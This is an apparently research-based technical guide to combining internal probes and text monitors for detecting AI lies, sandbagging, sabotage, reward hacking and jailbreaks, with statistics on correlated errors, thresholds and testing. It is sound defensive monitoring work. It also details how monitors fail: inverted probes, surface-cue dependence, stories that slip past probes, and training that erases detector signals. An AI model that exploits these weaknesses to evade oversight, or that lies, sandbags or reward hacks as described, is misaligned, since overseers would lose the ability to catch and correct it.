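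These were validation scores, and teams had tuned their detectors against them for weeks. The final ranking used the mean AUROC over ten hidden datasets. *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) reports that the winner of the internal-access track scored the suspect model's own judgement of its transcript, much like EleutherAI's first internal signal. Al Zami and colleagues tested a detector that adds two directions in activation space, neither trained on labelled lies. It would have placed 16th of 30, below a supervised probe.

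### Do internal signals add little?

The contest results could mean that access to a model's internals adds little once a good text monitor is in place. The small gap between the tracks supports this, as do the weak baseline probes. EleutherAI suspects that most of the strong entries in the second track were also mainly text-based. One probe in that track, Team JSR's *Aletheia's Quest white-box probe*, reads the activations of the trusted judge as it processes the transcript, rather than those of the suspect model.

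AUROC may understate the benefit, however. Adding the internal signals raised EleutherAI's balanced accuracy from 0.832 to 0.890, which removes about a third of the errors, though balanced accuracy depends on the threshold as well as the ranking. The comparison also provides little evidence about probes in particular, because the detector used its probe only on a narrow set of transcripts and the self-evaluation is based on output probabilities.

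The other reading is that the contest contained lies that a knowledgeable reader could catch by checking facts. In the development data, one model's answer described Fiji as a brand of bottled water, and another's gave hydrogen's atomic number as 2. A judge that can already recognize the right answer has little need for the suspect's activations. EleutherAI acknowledges this limitation and found that a judge's own knowledge could help it spot false claims of ignorance. The team expects such methods to become less effective when the suspect has more knowledge than the judge, or when the deception consists of omissions and slanted reports of a long task.

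Both readings can be true, since the contest shows how little these internal signals added for these lies. Results elsewhere are mixed. Hollinsworth and colleagues found that their probes slightly outperformed action-only text monitors on sabotage. They cite one study in which probes matched or beat text monitors at predicting from a model's reasoning whether its answer would be safe, and another in which internal access did not help an automated agent audit models for hidden flaws.

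### Lies that leave no evidence in the text

The case for internal signals is strongest when a lie and an honest answer use the same words. In one Liars' Bench dataset, a model is asked whether it knows the answer to a hazardous question. "I do not know the answer" is a lie if the model has shown elsewhere that it knows, and honest otherwise. A text judge was the best detector on the benchmark overall but could not detect the lies in this dataset.

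Even here, a detector can score well by recognizing a type of reply rather than detecting lies. In the Llama-3.3-70B data, 125 of the 139 lies were denials of knowledge, while many honest replies were not. Al Zami and colleagues found that checking only whether a reply denied knowledge gave an AUROC of 0.916. They therefore also tested detectors on just the replies that read exactly "I do not know the answer." Because these replies all have the same wording, it can't be used to separate the 78 lies from the 112 honest replies.

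To find a signal that might still work, they collected 60 questions whose answers the model knew and 60 that nobody could answer, such as questions about unrecorded details of real places. They placed the same written denials after every question, averaged the activations over each reply, and used the difference between the two groups' averages as a direction. Because both groups had the same replies, the direction could not simply reflect the wording of the replies.

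When lies and honest denials had identical wording, this direction separated them better than random directions did on two models and narrowly on a third, but it failed on the fourth. The test does not control for the questions, which differed between lies and honest denials. The direction also used the benchmark's question format, so it may not work on denials in ordinary conversation.

Hollinsworth and colleagues kept the conversations nearly identical and changed the model instead. They trained two models that denied having the same hidden goal, although only one had it. With the written reasoning removed, their axial probe distinguished the true denials from the false ones with an AUROC of 0.995. A single pair of models is limited evidence, because fine-tuning can shift all of one model's scores for reasons unrelated to lying. The probe's lower median on the eight hidden-goal models described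 earlier is a better guide to what a builder can expect.

These cases also show a weakness of the usual cascade. If a text monitor makes the final decision, it can dismiss a correct alarm from the probe because the transcript looks innocent. For questions about a model's knowledge or goals, the builder should keep the probe's score in the final decision, as Anthropic's system does, or send a strong probe alarm to a person.

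EleutherAI suggests letting a language model learn when a particular internal signal is informative. Its own detector uses a fixed rule, which is to rely on the probe when the judge has no claim to check. A learned rule could cover more situations, but it would need labelled examples in which the text monitor fails and the probe succeeds, and most lie-detection datasets have few of these.

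## Checking whether the signals fail together

A probe and a text monitor can miss the same cases even when they take different inputs, because their errors can have a common cause. The usual causes are wrong labels, surface cues in the text, mistaken beliefs in the monitored model, and a change of setting. Builders should test for each cause separately because each needs a different fix.

### Wrong labels

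Scattered labelling mistakes mostly make each probe noisier. Systematic mistakes are worse, because every probe can learn the same wrong rule from them. For example, the lie-detection contest's definition counts a reply as a lie even if it openly says it will answer deceptively and then states that Ankara is in Luxembourg. EleutherAI points out that such a reply misleads nobody. Any probe trained on these labels may learn to flag announced falsehoods, and averaging several such probes would preserve the mistake.

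The quickest test is to reread the cases where all the signals agree but contradict the label. In each case, either the label is wrong or the signals share an error. A slower test is to have someone else label part of the training data under a different rule, retrain one probe on that part, and check whether its errors become less correlated with those of the other signals.

Wrong labels in the test data make good detectors appear to fail together. Suppose two detectors are each right 95% of the time and err independently. If 5% of the test labels are wrong at random, both detectors will usually disagree with the same wrong labels and be counted as wrong together, so their errors will appear to correlate at 0.45. The builder should therefore correct the test labels before measuring correlation.

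### Surface cues

Probes can share an error because they all react to the same words or phrasing. A builder can check for this by training a text-only classifier on the same examples, as Wang and colleagues did with their word-counting classifier. On data similar to its training data, its accuracy was usually above 95%, close to the probes' accuracy.

Phrasing explained most of the probes' false alarms on harmless versions of harmful requests. When GPT-4o reworded those versions to change their form too, the false alarm rate on two of the datasets fell from roughly 64–79% to 0–17%.

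On Llama-3.1-8B, probes at the first, middle and last layers were all at least 97.9% accurate on familiar data, but they caught only 23%, 32% and 42% of the harmful prompts in a new dataset. These figures don't show how many of the prompts were caught by at least one probe, because that depends on whether the probes missed the same ones. If they missed prompts independently, the total would be about 70%. If the two weaker probes caught only prompts that the best one also caught, it would be 42%.

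Changing the type of classifier did not help much either. On Gemma-3-4B, a support vector machine, a logistic regression and a small neural network each classified only about 23 to 30% of the harmless rewrites correctly.

A fairer test of what probes add uses texts where the same alarming words appear in both classes. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) trained probes on four base models with XSTest, a set of 450 prompts that pairs questions such as how to kill a Python process with questions such as how to kill a person. On kinds of prompt held out from training, the probes scored 0.878 to 0.931 AUROC, compared with 0.728 for the best text-only classifier.

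On another benchmark, OR-Bench, the probes' lead shrank to between 0.03 and 0.20. At their default threshold, they flagged 29 to 42% of harmless prompts that sounded harmful, but at most 3% of ordinary instructions. The probes therefore used more than individual words, but they partly detected the appearance of harm. Some of the false alarms may be labelling errors, since the labels came from the benchmark's own moderation process.

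Probes do not have to depend on wording. *Structured but Silent* (2026) used probes to predict which capabilities a request requires, and tested them on 220 requests with misleading wording. The probes were right 79% of the time, compared with about 62% for classifiers based on short phrases or sentence embeddings.

Another test is to delete the telltale words. *The Illusion of Intent* reports that this lowered the AUROC of probes for malicious intent from 1.0 to below 0.10. The probes clearly depended on those words, but a probe with no information would still score about 0.5. A score below 0.10 means that something in the edited prompts made the probes usually rank malicious prompts below benign ones. Deleting words also produces unnatural text, which may account for part of the drop.

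A probe can also respond to a prompt's layout. Some researchers have used probes to argue that models recognise when they are being tested. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* separated a prompt's purpose from its format and found that such probes responded overwhelmingly to the structured format typical of benchmarks.

A text-only classifier can also show how much of the correlation between two signals comes from wording. If signals A and B have an error correlation of ρ_AB, and each correlates with the text-only score T within a class, the correlation that remains after removing the linear effect of T is

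(ρ_AB − ρ_AT·ρ_BT) / √((1 − ρ_AT²)(1 − ρ_BT²))

Suppose two probes' errors correlate with each other at 0.6 and with the text-only score at 0.7. Controlling for the text-only score lowers the correlation between the probes' errors to 0.22, so most of the shared error follows the wording, and training data with the same words in both classes should reduce it. If each probe's errors correlated with the text-only score at only 0.2, the remaining correlation would be 0.58, and the builder would have to look for another cause.

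### Mistaken beliefs in the monitored model

A model can be wrong without any internal sign of doubt. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) distinguishes between made-up answers with no basis in what the model has learned and those that follow a false association. Producing the second kind is so similar to recalling a true fact that the model's activations mainly show whether it is recalling something, and much less whether the answer is true.

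If the detector is meant to catch factual errors, all the probes on the model may miss the same false answer. If it is meant to catch lies, the probes are correct not to flag a sincere mistake, but a text monitor that checks facts will raise a false alarm. A builder can distinguish lies from sincere mistakes by asking the model the same question several times when it has no reason to lie.

*Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) studied factual errors by drawing 15 extra answers to each question. It called an error self-consistent if all the answers had the same meaning. Probes trained and tested on the same question set had AUROCs of 0.86 to 0.96 on errors that varied between answers, but only 0.75 to 0.86 on self-consistent ones. The AUROC of a method based on disagreement among the answers fell from 0.82–0.92 to 0.36–0.54, as one would expect when the answers all agree.

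A second model often doesn't make the same mistake. Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made self-consistent errors. Tan and colleagues therefore had a second model read the first model's answer, trained a probe on the second model's activations, and took a weighted average of that probe's score and the score from the first model's probe. The table shows the AUROC for detecting Qwen2.5-7B's self-consistent errors on science questions. That model's own probe scored 0.825.

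| Second model | Its probe alone | Both probes |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.813 | 0.836 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.813 | 0.845 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.869 | 0.869 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.874 | 0.879 |

With the two large models, nearly all of the improvement comes from a better probe. When the second model was Qwen2.5-72B, the weight chosen on validation data gave Qwen2.5-7B's own probe no influence.

The two small models give better evidence that combining probes helps. Their probes are equally accurate and slightly weaker than the original, but adding the Llama probe raises AUROC by 0.020 and adding the Qwen probe raises it by 0.011. If the scores follow bell curves of equal spread, these gains imply error correlations with the original of about 0.6 for Llama and 0.7 for Qwen. This single comparison on one set of questions suggests that a model from another family shares somewhat fewer mistakes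 with the original.

### Monitors that share the suspect's knowledge

A text monitor corrects a mistaken belief only if it does not share that belief. EleutherAI tested how much judges depend on such shared knowledge. It asked Gemma 3 27B several hundred trivia questions five times each, and kept 60 that the model always answered correctly and 60 that it always got wrong. It then attached the same reply to every question: "I'm sorry, I don't know the answer to that one." The reply is false for the first 60 questions and true for the other 60, but its wording doesn't reveal which.

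Three judge models from different families still told the two groups apart, with AUROCs between 0.66 and 0.76. The researchers also tested whether one judge, Qwen 3.5 9B, could answer each question itself without seeing the reply, and that result alone separated the groups with an AUROC of about 0.82. When they compared only questions with the same result on this test, the judge did no better than chance. It was apparently using its own knowledge as a proxy for the suspect's.

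The proxy works because the models have similar gaps in their knowledge. If one model did not know an answer, the other did not know it either about 96% of the time, compared with a baseline of roughly 23%. This overlap makes a judge with similar knowledge useful against false claims of ignorance, but less able to catch a falsehood that both models believe. A judge with different knowledge is therefore more useful against factual errors.

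In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often language models make the same mistakes. They compared the answers that 71 models on one leaderboard gave to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models and usually ten options per question, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% at random.

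Models shared more mistakes when they came from the same company or had the same architecture. More accurate models also shared more mistakes, even when their companies and architectures differed. Replacing a weak monitor with a stronger one may therefore make the remaining errors more like those of the other monitors.

These percentages show how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong, but not how often both are wrong, so they are not error correlations. Some wrong options are also more tempting than others, and a few questions probably have wrong answer keys, so random choice is too low a baseline.

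Kim and colleagues also found that when one model judged the others' answers, it overstated the accuracy of models weaker than itself, because it accepted wrong answers that matched its own. The effect was stronger for models from the same company as the judge.

Confidence does not reliably reveal these mistakes. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) compared GPT-4.1 with several Claude models on 46 hard science questions and found six that all four models got wrong. The models were highly confident in many of the wrong answers they shared. But the sample is small, and at least one comparison, with only 12 shared wrong answers, was not statistically significant.

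A builder can test for shared beliefs by asking the monitor the underlying questions without showing it the suspect's replies. If the monitor's detection errors are concentrated on questions it answers wrongly, using a monitor from another model family or giving the monitor reference documents should help more than adding another prompt for the same monitor.

### New settings and inverted probes

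Signals that err on different cases in one setting can all fail in another. EleutherAI ran five of its linear probes on a broad collection of deception datasets. Each probe did very well on some datasets, but each also scored deceptive replies lower than honest ones on at least one, by a statistically significant margin.

In an extreme case, a replication of Apollo's method on five open models with 1 to 9 billion parameters, probes trained on roleplaying replies had AUROCs of only 0.16 to 0.27 on sandbagging replies. An AUROC below 0.5 is worse than chance, so the probes tended to rank replies in the wrong order on all five models. The roleplaying replies are free-form dialogue, while the sandbagging ones answer multiple-choice questions, so the probes may have learned features of the format. Yoo and Skapars also tested a roleplaying probe on sandbagging, and its AUROC stayed above 0.5 with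 one of the same models, so the details of the method matter too.

Averaging inverted probes makes the ranking worse because it removes the noise that partly hid the inversion. An AUROC of 0.2 corresponds to a d′ of −1.19. If five such probes have an error correlation of 0.3, their average has a d′ of −1.79 and an AUROC of 0.10.

One inverted probe can undo the benefit of combining several good ones. Four probes with a d′ of 1.5 and an error correlation of 0.3 have a combined AUROC of 0.94. Adding a fifth probe with a d′ of −1.5 and the same error correlation lowers the combined AUROC to 0.83, below the 0.86 that each good probe reaches alone.

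Flipping the sign of the scores would turn an AUROC of 0.2 into 0.8, but the scores alone do not show when to flip them. A working probe and an inverted one can produce the same two clusters of scores, and only labelled cases from the new setting show which cluster contains the misbehavior. Flipping the probe everywhere would break it in the settings where it works.

Unlabelled data can sometimes show that a probe has inverted. If one probe inverts and another does not, their scores may start to move in opposite directions over a mixture of bad and harmless cases, though this does not show which probe is wrong. If both invert, their scores still agree, so nothing looks unusual.

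A stronger inversion takes fewer labels to confirm. By a standard approximation, ten bad and ten harmless cases are usually enough to show that an AUROC of 0.2 is below 0.5, while an AUROC of 0.4 takes about 65 of each. A builder with that many labels can also retrain the probe or drop it, and either is safer than flipping a weak signal.

Some changes of setting do less damage. Tsatsos applied each probe unchanged to two models developed from the one it was trained on. The direction separating harmful from harmless prompts had rotated by 17 to 35 degrees, but AUROC on XSTest changed by no more than 0.027. Switching from XSTest to OR-Bench without changing the model lowered AUROC by 0.09 to 0.24.

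Some changes to the input disrupt only some of the signals. *Latent Undertow* (2026) found that an ordinary typo strongly disturbs the activation at the affected token, but that the disturbance fades within a few tokens. A probe that reads only the affected token fails, while one that reads a few tokens later can still work. Using probes at both positions therefore gives some protection that two probes at the same position would not.

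To test whether the signals fail together, a builder can hold out one scenario at a time and record each signal's AUROC on it. A table with signals as rows and scenarios as columns then shows which signals drop below 0.5 on the same scenarios. If all of them do, only new training data or a different kind of signal will help.

### Correlation and double faults

The first thing to measure is the correlation between the signals' errors within each class, because it limits how much averaging equally good signals can improve detection. A builder also needs to know which bad cases every signal misses, which this correlation doesn't show because it summarises all cases.

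The double-fault rate measures shared errors directly. *Measures of Diversity in Classifier Ensembles* (Kuncheva and Whitaker, 2003) defines it as the share of cases that two classifiers both get wrong. As with the correlation, a builder should calculate it separately for each class.

Suppose there are 200 bad cases, and two detectors each catch 120 of them at their chosen thresholds.

| | B catches | B misses |
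|---|---|---|
| A catches | 90 | 30 |
| A misses | 30 | 50 |

The double-fault rate among bad cases is 50/200, or 25%. Independent misses would give 40% × 40% = 16%. The correlation between the two detectors' verdicts is

(90 × 50 − 30 × 30) / √(120 × 80 × 120 × 80) = 0.375

If an alarm from either detector counts, the pair catches 150 of the 200 cases. No other rule for combining these alarms can catch more without flagging cases where neither detector raised an alarm. Averaging the scores can catch more if some of the 50 missed cases scored just below both thresholds. The builder should therefore look at the scores of the missed cases as well as count them, and read the texts to see which of the four causes applies.

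The same table for harmless cases shows how often two detectors raise false alarms together. If each detector flags 1% of harmless cases and their errors are independent, about 0.01% of harmless cases would be flagged by both. If 0.5% are flagged by both, half of each detector's false alarms are shared.

### Why diversity scores predict little

Kuncheva and Whitaker tested ten diversity scores, including the error correlation and the double-fault rate, and found that choosing the set of signals with the highest score is unreliable.

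Many diversity scores do not depend on which classifiers are right. If two classifiers are always right and a third is always wrong, their majority vote is always right. If two are always wrong and one is always right, the majority vote is always wrong, although the classifiers disagree exactly as much as before.

A low average correlation across pairs can also hide one pair that often fails together. In one of Kuncheva and Whitaker's examples, three classifiers are each right on 18 of 30 cases. Their mean error correlation is −0.06, which looks ideal, and at least one of them is right on every case. But their majority vote is right on only 17 cases, one fewer than each classifier alone. The first two classifiers have an error correlation of 0.44 and outvote the third on eight cases that only the third gets right. The third's negative correlations with the other two, −0.39 and −0.25, pull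 the mean below zero.

Kuncheva and Whitaker simulated classifiers with nearly equal accuracy and nearly equal correlations between pairs, which is close to the conditions under which the formula for averaging holds. All ten scores predicted the gain over the best member very well, with rank correlations of at least 0.94 in absolute value. Kuncheva and Whitaker then listed every possible pattern of right and wrong answers for three classifiers that are each right on 18 of 30 cases. This allowed the correlations to differ from pair to pair, and the rank correlations fell to between 0.51 and 0.74.

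The diversity scores were even weaker predictors on real data. Kuncheva and Whitaker built 14,700 teams of three classifiers to diagnose breast cancer, giving each member different measurements. When they averaged the members' outputs, the correlation between members' errors had a rank correlation of only −0.15 with the team's gain over its best member. The best of the ten scores reached 0.47. The members differed in accuracy as well as in their errors, and the gains were small, so a diversity score had little to predict. Probes from neighbouring layers also tend to differ in accuracy and gain little from being combined.

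Text monitors show a similar pattern. In *Decorrelation Is Not Complementarity*, Jha (2026) found that low correlation between monitors barely predicted the gain from combining them, and that the gain shrank as the individual monitors improved.

The builder therefore has to measure the gain directly, by comparing the combination with the best single signal on held-out scenarios at the same false-positive rate, as in the last step of stacking. The builder should choose that signal using other data, because choosing it on the held-out scenarios would understate the gain. Comparing the combination with an average signal would overstate the gain.

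The result for each scenario matters more than the mean. Suppose the combination changes recall by +9, +7, +6, +4 and −16 percentage points on five held-out scenarios. The mean gain is 2 points, but the last scenario probably contains an inverted signal or a shared surface cue. Removing one signal at a time and repeating the comparison shows which signal causes the loss and whether the gains elsewhere depend on it. To estimate uncertainty, the builder should resample whole scenarios, because hundreds of replies from one scenario can share the same failure.

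## Setting the alarm threshold and testing the whole detector

The right threshold depends on how rare the misbehavior is and how many false alarms the operator can handle. In a million exchanges, ten of them bad, a detector with 90% recall and a 0.1% false-positive rate raises 9 true alarms and about 1,000 false ones. Fewer than one alarm in a hundred is real. In general,

odds that an alarm is real = (bad cases / harmless cases) × (recall / false-positive rate)

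In the example, this comes to about 1/100,000 × 900, or 0.009. For half of the alarms to be real at the same recall, the false-positive rate would have to fall to 0.0009%. If the scores follow bell curves, this requires a d′ of about 5.6 instead of 4.4.

### Starting from the number of alarms

A builder can choose the threshold based on how many alarms reviewers can read. If they can read 200 a day and the system handles a million exchanges a day, the false-positive rate has to be about 0.02%. Raising the example detector's threshold to reach that rate lowers its recall from 90% to 80%, so reviewers would find eight of the ten bad exchanges among about 208 alarms.

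The acceptable number of false alarms also depends on what an alarm does. Wrongly refusing a thousand users is a serious problem, while sending a thousand extra exchanges to a text monitor only adds a little computation. The detector can therefore apply two thresholds to the same score, a low one for escalation and a higher one for refusal.

Some misbehavior, such as reward hacking, is common. An agent reward hacks when it satisfies a task's grading without doing what the task was meant to achieve, for example by copying a remembered solution. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) reports this in 50 to 96% of runs by three strong open models on three benchmarks. If half of 1,000 runs are bad, the example detector raises 450 true alarms and probably no false ones. The share of alarms that are real on such a benchmark is therefore a poor guide to the share where misbehavior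 is rare.

Even a strict threshold can produce many false alarms when a detector screens a large number of transcripts. Goodfire notes that a recent Anthropic investigation of cybersecurity incidents covered 481 million transcripts. At a 0.1% false-positive rate, that many harmless transcripts would produce 481,000 false alarms.

The builder must also decide what counts as one case, such as a single step or a whole run. If a detector has a 1% false-positive rate per step and its errors are independent, an honest agent that takes 50 steps has a 39% chance of triggering at least one false alarm. That chance is lower if false alarms cluster in a few runs. Recall also depends on what counts as a case. A detector that catches 30% of bad steps would flag at least one step in 97% of ten-step side tasks if its misses were independent, but in only 30% of them if it caught either every step of a side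 task or none.

### Weighing false alarms against misses

A builder can choose the threshold that minimises a weighted combination of error rates, instead of fixing the false-positive rate in advance. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* weights the false-positive rate on ordinary traffic at 50, the miss rate at 5 and the false-positive rate on harmless security questions at 2.

These weights combine two things, the cost of each mistake and how often the occasion for it arises. The expected cost per exchange is

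cost = (1 − π)·f·A + π·(1 − r)·M

where π is the share of bad exchanges, f the false-positive rate, r the recall, A the cost of a false alarm and M the cost of a miss. If one prompt in 100,000 were an attack, weighting ordinary false alarms ten times as heavily as misses would mean that one miss costs as much as about 10,000 false alarms. A builder who finds that figure too high or too low should change the weights.

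A threshold chosen to minimise weighted error can produce more alarms than reviewers can check. With the 10-to-1 weighting and bell-curve scores, this threshold gives a false-positive rate of 1.2% for a detector with a d′ of 3 and 0.5% for one with a d′ of 4. If reviewers' time is the limit, it is safer to set the threshold for a fixed false-positive rate.

### How many cases the test needs

If a detector's true false-positive rate is 0.1%, the chance that it raises no alarm on n independent harmless cases is 0.999ⁿ. This falls to 5% when n is about 3,000. A builder therefore needs about 3,000 harmless cases with no alarms to claim, with 95% confidence, that the rate is below 0.1%. If there is one alarm, the builder needs about 4,700 cases to make the same claim.

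For other rates, the upper limit after n cases without an alarm is roughly 3/n. The plain attention probe in the Gemini study raised no alarms on 812 long harmless prompts, which rules out rates above about 0.4% but not a rate of 0.1%.

Collecting more than the minimum number of cases is wise because a good detector can fail such a test by bad luck. A detector with a true rate of 0.05% has only a 22% chance of raising no alarm in 3,000 cases. With 20,000 cases, it has about a 79% chance of showing that its rate is below 0.1%.

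Related cases contain less information than independent ones. If an episode (one complete run of an agent) has 50 steps and the false alarms within it correlate at 0.1, the 50 steps are equivalent to about 8.5 independent ones, by the formula for the effective number of signals. The builder then needs roughly 17,700 harmless steps, from about 350 episodes, to match 3,000 independent cases.

Setting the threshold also requires many harmless cases. If the builder sets it at the tenth-highest score among 10,000 independent harmless cases, the true false-positive rate will usually lie between 0.05% and 0.17%. With the hundredth-highest score among 100,000 cases, the range narrows to 0.08–0.12%.

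Ordinary traffic can provide these harmless cases without labels if misbehavior is rare. If one exchange in 100,000 is bad, a random sample of 20,000 contains 0.2 bad ones on average. Treating the whole sample as harmless makes the estimated false-positive rate slightly too high, which is the safer direction, and a reviewer can read the few highest-scoring exchanges to remove any real misbehavior. This would not work for the reward hacking that Goodfire measured.

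Bad cases are usually scarcer than good ones, so recall is hard to estimate precisely. If a detector catches nine out of ten bad cases, its true recall could be from about 55% to almost 100%. Even catching 20 out of 20 shows only that recall is probably above 86%.

### Four sets of data

A builder needs separate data for four jobs.

| Job | Data |
|---|---|
| Training the probes | Bad and harmless cases from varied scenarios |
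| Fitting weights and choosing layers, pooling rules and seeds | Bad and harmless cases from other scenarios |
| Setting the threshold | Thousands of recent harmless cases like the traffic to be monitored |
| Testing | Bad and harmless cases from scenarios in none of the other sets |

The probes and weights can be fitted on the same data if the weights are fitted to out-of-fold scores, as in the stacking procedure described earlier. The threshold has to be set on separate harmless cases, because the probes and weights have already adapted to the cases used to fit them. A threshold based on those cases would probably be too low, so the detector would raise more false alarms than planned.

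As in stacking, the data has to be split by scenario, not by row. For attacks by people, it is natural to split by attacker, because one person may reuse the same trick many times. Cunningham and colleagues therefore tested only on attackers whose attacks they had left out of training.

New scenarios can still contain familiar kinds of misbehavior. To estimate how the detector would do on an unfamiliar kind, the builder leaves one kind out of training, weight fitting and all other choices, tests the detector on that kind, and repeats this for each kind. With six kinds, this means building the detector six times. The builder can then train the final version on all six.

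Testing a detector on only one kind of attack left out of its training data is not enough to show how well it handles new attacks. In the Gemini study, the rolling-mean attention probe missed 2.4% of attacks disguised by known jailbreak techniques but 42% of those rewritten as stories, and both kinds appeared only in the test data. Researchers who tested only one of these kinds could have concluded that the probe handles new attacks very well or very badly.

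Attacks that rewrite a harmful request can also make its label wrong, because the rewritten request may no longer be harmful. For the stories, the Gemini researchers had a language model check that the answers were still harmful. Without this check, some apparent misses might have been correct decisions.

### Comparisons for a claimed gain

A combined detector can beat a weak baseline for reasons that have nothing to do with combining. The following comparisons test the main alternatives.

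| Compare the detector with | Explanation tested |
|---|---|
| The best single signal, chosen on validation data | One good signal accounts for the result |
| The plain average of the same signals | The learned weights add nothing |
| A joint probe of equal size, trained on the same data | The number of weights matters, not the separate signals |
| A text monitor of equal running cost | The same compute would do more elsewhere |
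| The detector without each signal in turn | Some signals contribute nothing or do harm |

Each detector being compared needs its own threshold, set to give the same false-positive rate on the same harmless cases. If they all shared one threshold, a detector with generally higher scores would appear to have better recall only because it raises more alarms, both true and false.

To match compute, the builder has to know how much traffic reaches the classifier, the stage that uses the most compute. If a cascade escalates 5.5% of exchanges, a fair comparison would be a text monitor that reads every exchange and uses about one-eighteenth as much compute per exchange as the classifier.

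Test data can underestimate the share of traffic that a probe will escalate. In a test on collected attacks, Cunningham and colleagues found that a cascade of a probe and a classifier could stop more attacks than the classifier alone with one-hundredth of the compute. In production, the probe escalated 5.5% of traffic, which reduced compute about eighteenfold. The difference need not come from the traffic, because the researchers may have chosen a looser escalation threshold for production.

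After removing a signal, the builder should refit the weights and reset the threshold before measuring recall. If two probes nearly duplicate each other, removing either one changes little, so the builder might drop both. To avoid this, the builder should remove one, refit, and repeat the comparison for the remaining signals.

Choosing the best of many combinations by their test-set recall also overstates the winner's recall. Suppose 20 combinations all have a true recall of 60% and the test has 100 independent bad cases. Each measured recall then has a standard deviation of 4.9 percentage points. If the 20 results varied independently, the best would appear about nine points better than it is. Combinations of the same signals tend to catch and miss the same cases, so the exaggeration is usually smaller. With a correlation of 0.8 between their results, it would be about four points.

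### Resampling whole episodes

Steps from one episode share a task, a context and often a plan, so they aren't independent evidence. For example, 200 bad episodes of 20 steps each give 4,000 bad steps. If the detector catches 60% of them, treating the steps as independent gives a 95% margin of error of 1.5 percentage points. If detections within an episode have a correlation of 0.5, the correct margin is about 4.9 points.

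The bootstrap handles this without a formula. The builder draws episodes at random, with replacement, until there are as many as in the original test. Each drawn episode keeps all its steps. The builder calculates the difference in recall between the two detectors on this new set, then repeats the procedure about 1,000 times. The middle 95% of the differences form the interval. The builder must score both detectors on the same drawn episodes so that variation in episode difficulty largely cancels.

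Hollinsworth and colleagues calculated their recall intervals in this way, with 1,000 resamples of episodes. On SHADE-Arena, they had 700 episodes per agent but only 14 scenarios. Resampling episodes shows how much the results might change with new runs of the same scenarios. To estimate how much they might change with new scenarios, the builder has to resample scenarios, which usually gives a wider interval. If the gain from combining varied between scenarios with a standard deviation of ten points, the mean over 14 scenarios would have a margin of error of about six points, however many runs each scenario had.

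Training also adds uncertainty. To compare probe designs, the Gemini researchers used a bootstrap that resampled the 100 random seeds instead of the test prompts. The rolling-mean attention probe beat the plain attention probe in more than 99.6% of comparisons and won almost exactly half of its comparisons with AlphaEvolve's design. A lucky seed therefore does not explain the first result, but the bootstrap does not show how much either result depends on the particular test prompts. When Hollinsworth and colleagues measured the effect of more training data, their intervals accounted for the choice of both training transcripts and test episodes, which is the better approach.

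### How published tests measure up

Hollinsworth and colleagues set each detector's threshold at the 99th percentile of the harmless steps in the test itself. This fixes the false-positive rate at 1%, and the recall figures are what each detector could achieve if the builder already knew the right threshold. Because every detector had the same advantage, the comparisons between them are more trustworthy than the individual figures. A stronger test would set the threshold on some scenarios and measure both error rates on the others.

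The BashArena results also benefited from a question that described the misbehavior in the test. The researchers asked the model about "a hidden side task" because less specific questions gave false positives in the long episodes. The operator of a real monitor may not know in advance what misbehavior to ask about, and the researchers warn that false positives may be a challenge in realistic deployments.

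Their main comparison covers much of the list, but does not show whether one well-chosen layer would have done as well.

Cunningham and colleagues tuned the weights of their combinations on the test set. They could have avoided this with little downside by fixing equal weights in advance, or by tuning on half of the attackers and testing on the other half.

They set their thresholds on data from a different source than the attacks. For two of the earlier systems, they chose thresholds that refused 0.1% of conversations in WildChat, a set of public chats. In production, one system refused 0.073% of traffic and the other 0.038%. The WildChat rate was therefore a usable guide to the order of magnitude of the production rate, but it was too high by a different factor for each system, so no single correction would have fixed both.

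In their test on collected attacks, the researchers counted an attack as stopped if the classifier raised an alarm at any point in the reply. They note that this may underestimate the share of successful attacks, since an alarm near the end can come after the model has given the dangerous details. A builder of a live monitor should therefore also record how much harmful text the model produces before the alarm.

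The Gemini study separated its data most thoroughly. The harmless short prompts were about coding in the test set but not in the validation set, and the training traffic came from a different Google product than the validation and test traffic. The test therefore shows whether a threshold still works when the traffic changes. Across the 13 probe designs tested, false alarm rates on ordinary coding requests ranged from 0.1% to 1.9%.

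The drawback of this separation is that validation could miss some failures. The validation data contained no long prompts, so validation could not show that one MultiMax design would flag 82% of long harmless prompts. A builder can reduce this risk by including every known type of traffic in the validation set, and keeping different examples and some unfamiliar types for the final test.

### After deployment

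A probe's weights and threshold are fitted to one version of one model. An update may rotate the direction the probe uses and may shift all its scores. AUROC stays the same if the scores of both classes shift equally, but the false alarm rate at a fixed threshold changes. If every score rises by half a standard deviation, a threshold set for 0.1% false alarms gives 0.48%.

After every model update, the builder should run a fixed set of labelled texts through the new model and compare each signal's mean, spread and AUROC with the old values. The builder should also test the new model's own replies, because they may differ in style from the stored texts. If the signals still work, resetting their scales and the threshold on recent harmless traffic may be enough. Otherwise, the probes need retraining. Running the updated detector for a time without letting it act shows how many alarms it would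 raise.

Users and their requests change between updates, which can change the false-positive rate. At a rate of 0.1%, a system with a million exchanges a day raises about 1,000 false alarms daily, with a standard deviation of about 32 from chance alone, so a rise to 1,100 deserves investigation. A system with 10,000 exchanges a day raises only about ten, so its operator would have to compare totals over weeks or months.

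The operator should track each signal separately, because an increase in one can hide a decrease in another. The operator should also track the correlations between signals, because a change in them can increase false alarms even when no single signal raises more alarms than before. For example, a detector might average ten equally good signals whose errors correlate at 0.3 among harmless cases, with a threshold set for 0.1% false alarms. If the correlation rises to 0.5, false alarms rise to about 0.56%.

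When misbehavior is rare, an operator can learn almost nothing about recall from the alarm rate. If the detector in the opening example stopped catching any misbehavior, its alarms would fall only from 1,009 to 1,000. The operator can check recall by regularly running known bad cases through the system and adding new ones as attacks change. Training a model against its own detector can make the detector unreliable, because the training may remove the signal and leave the misbehavior.

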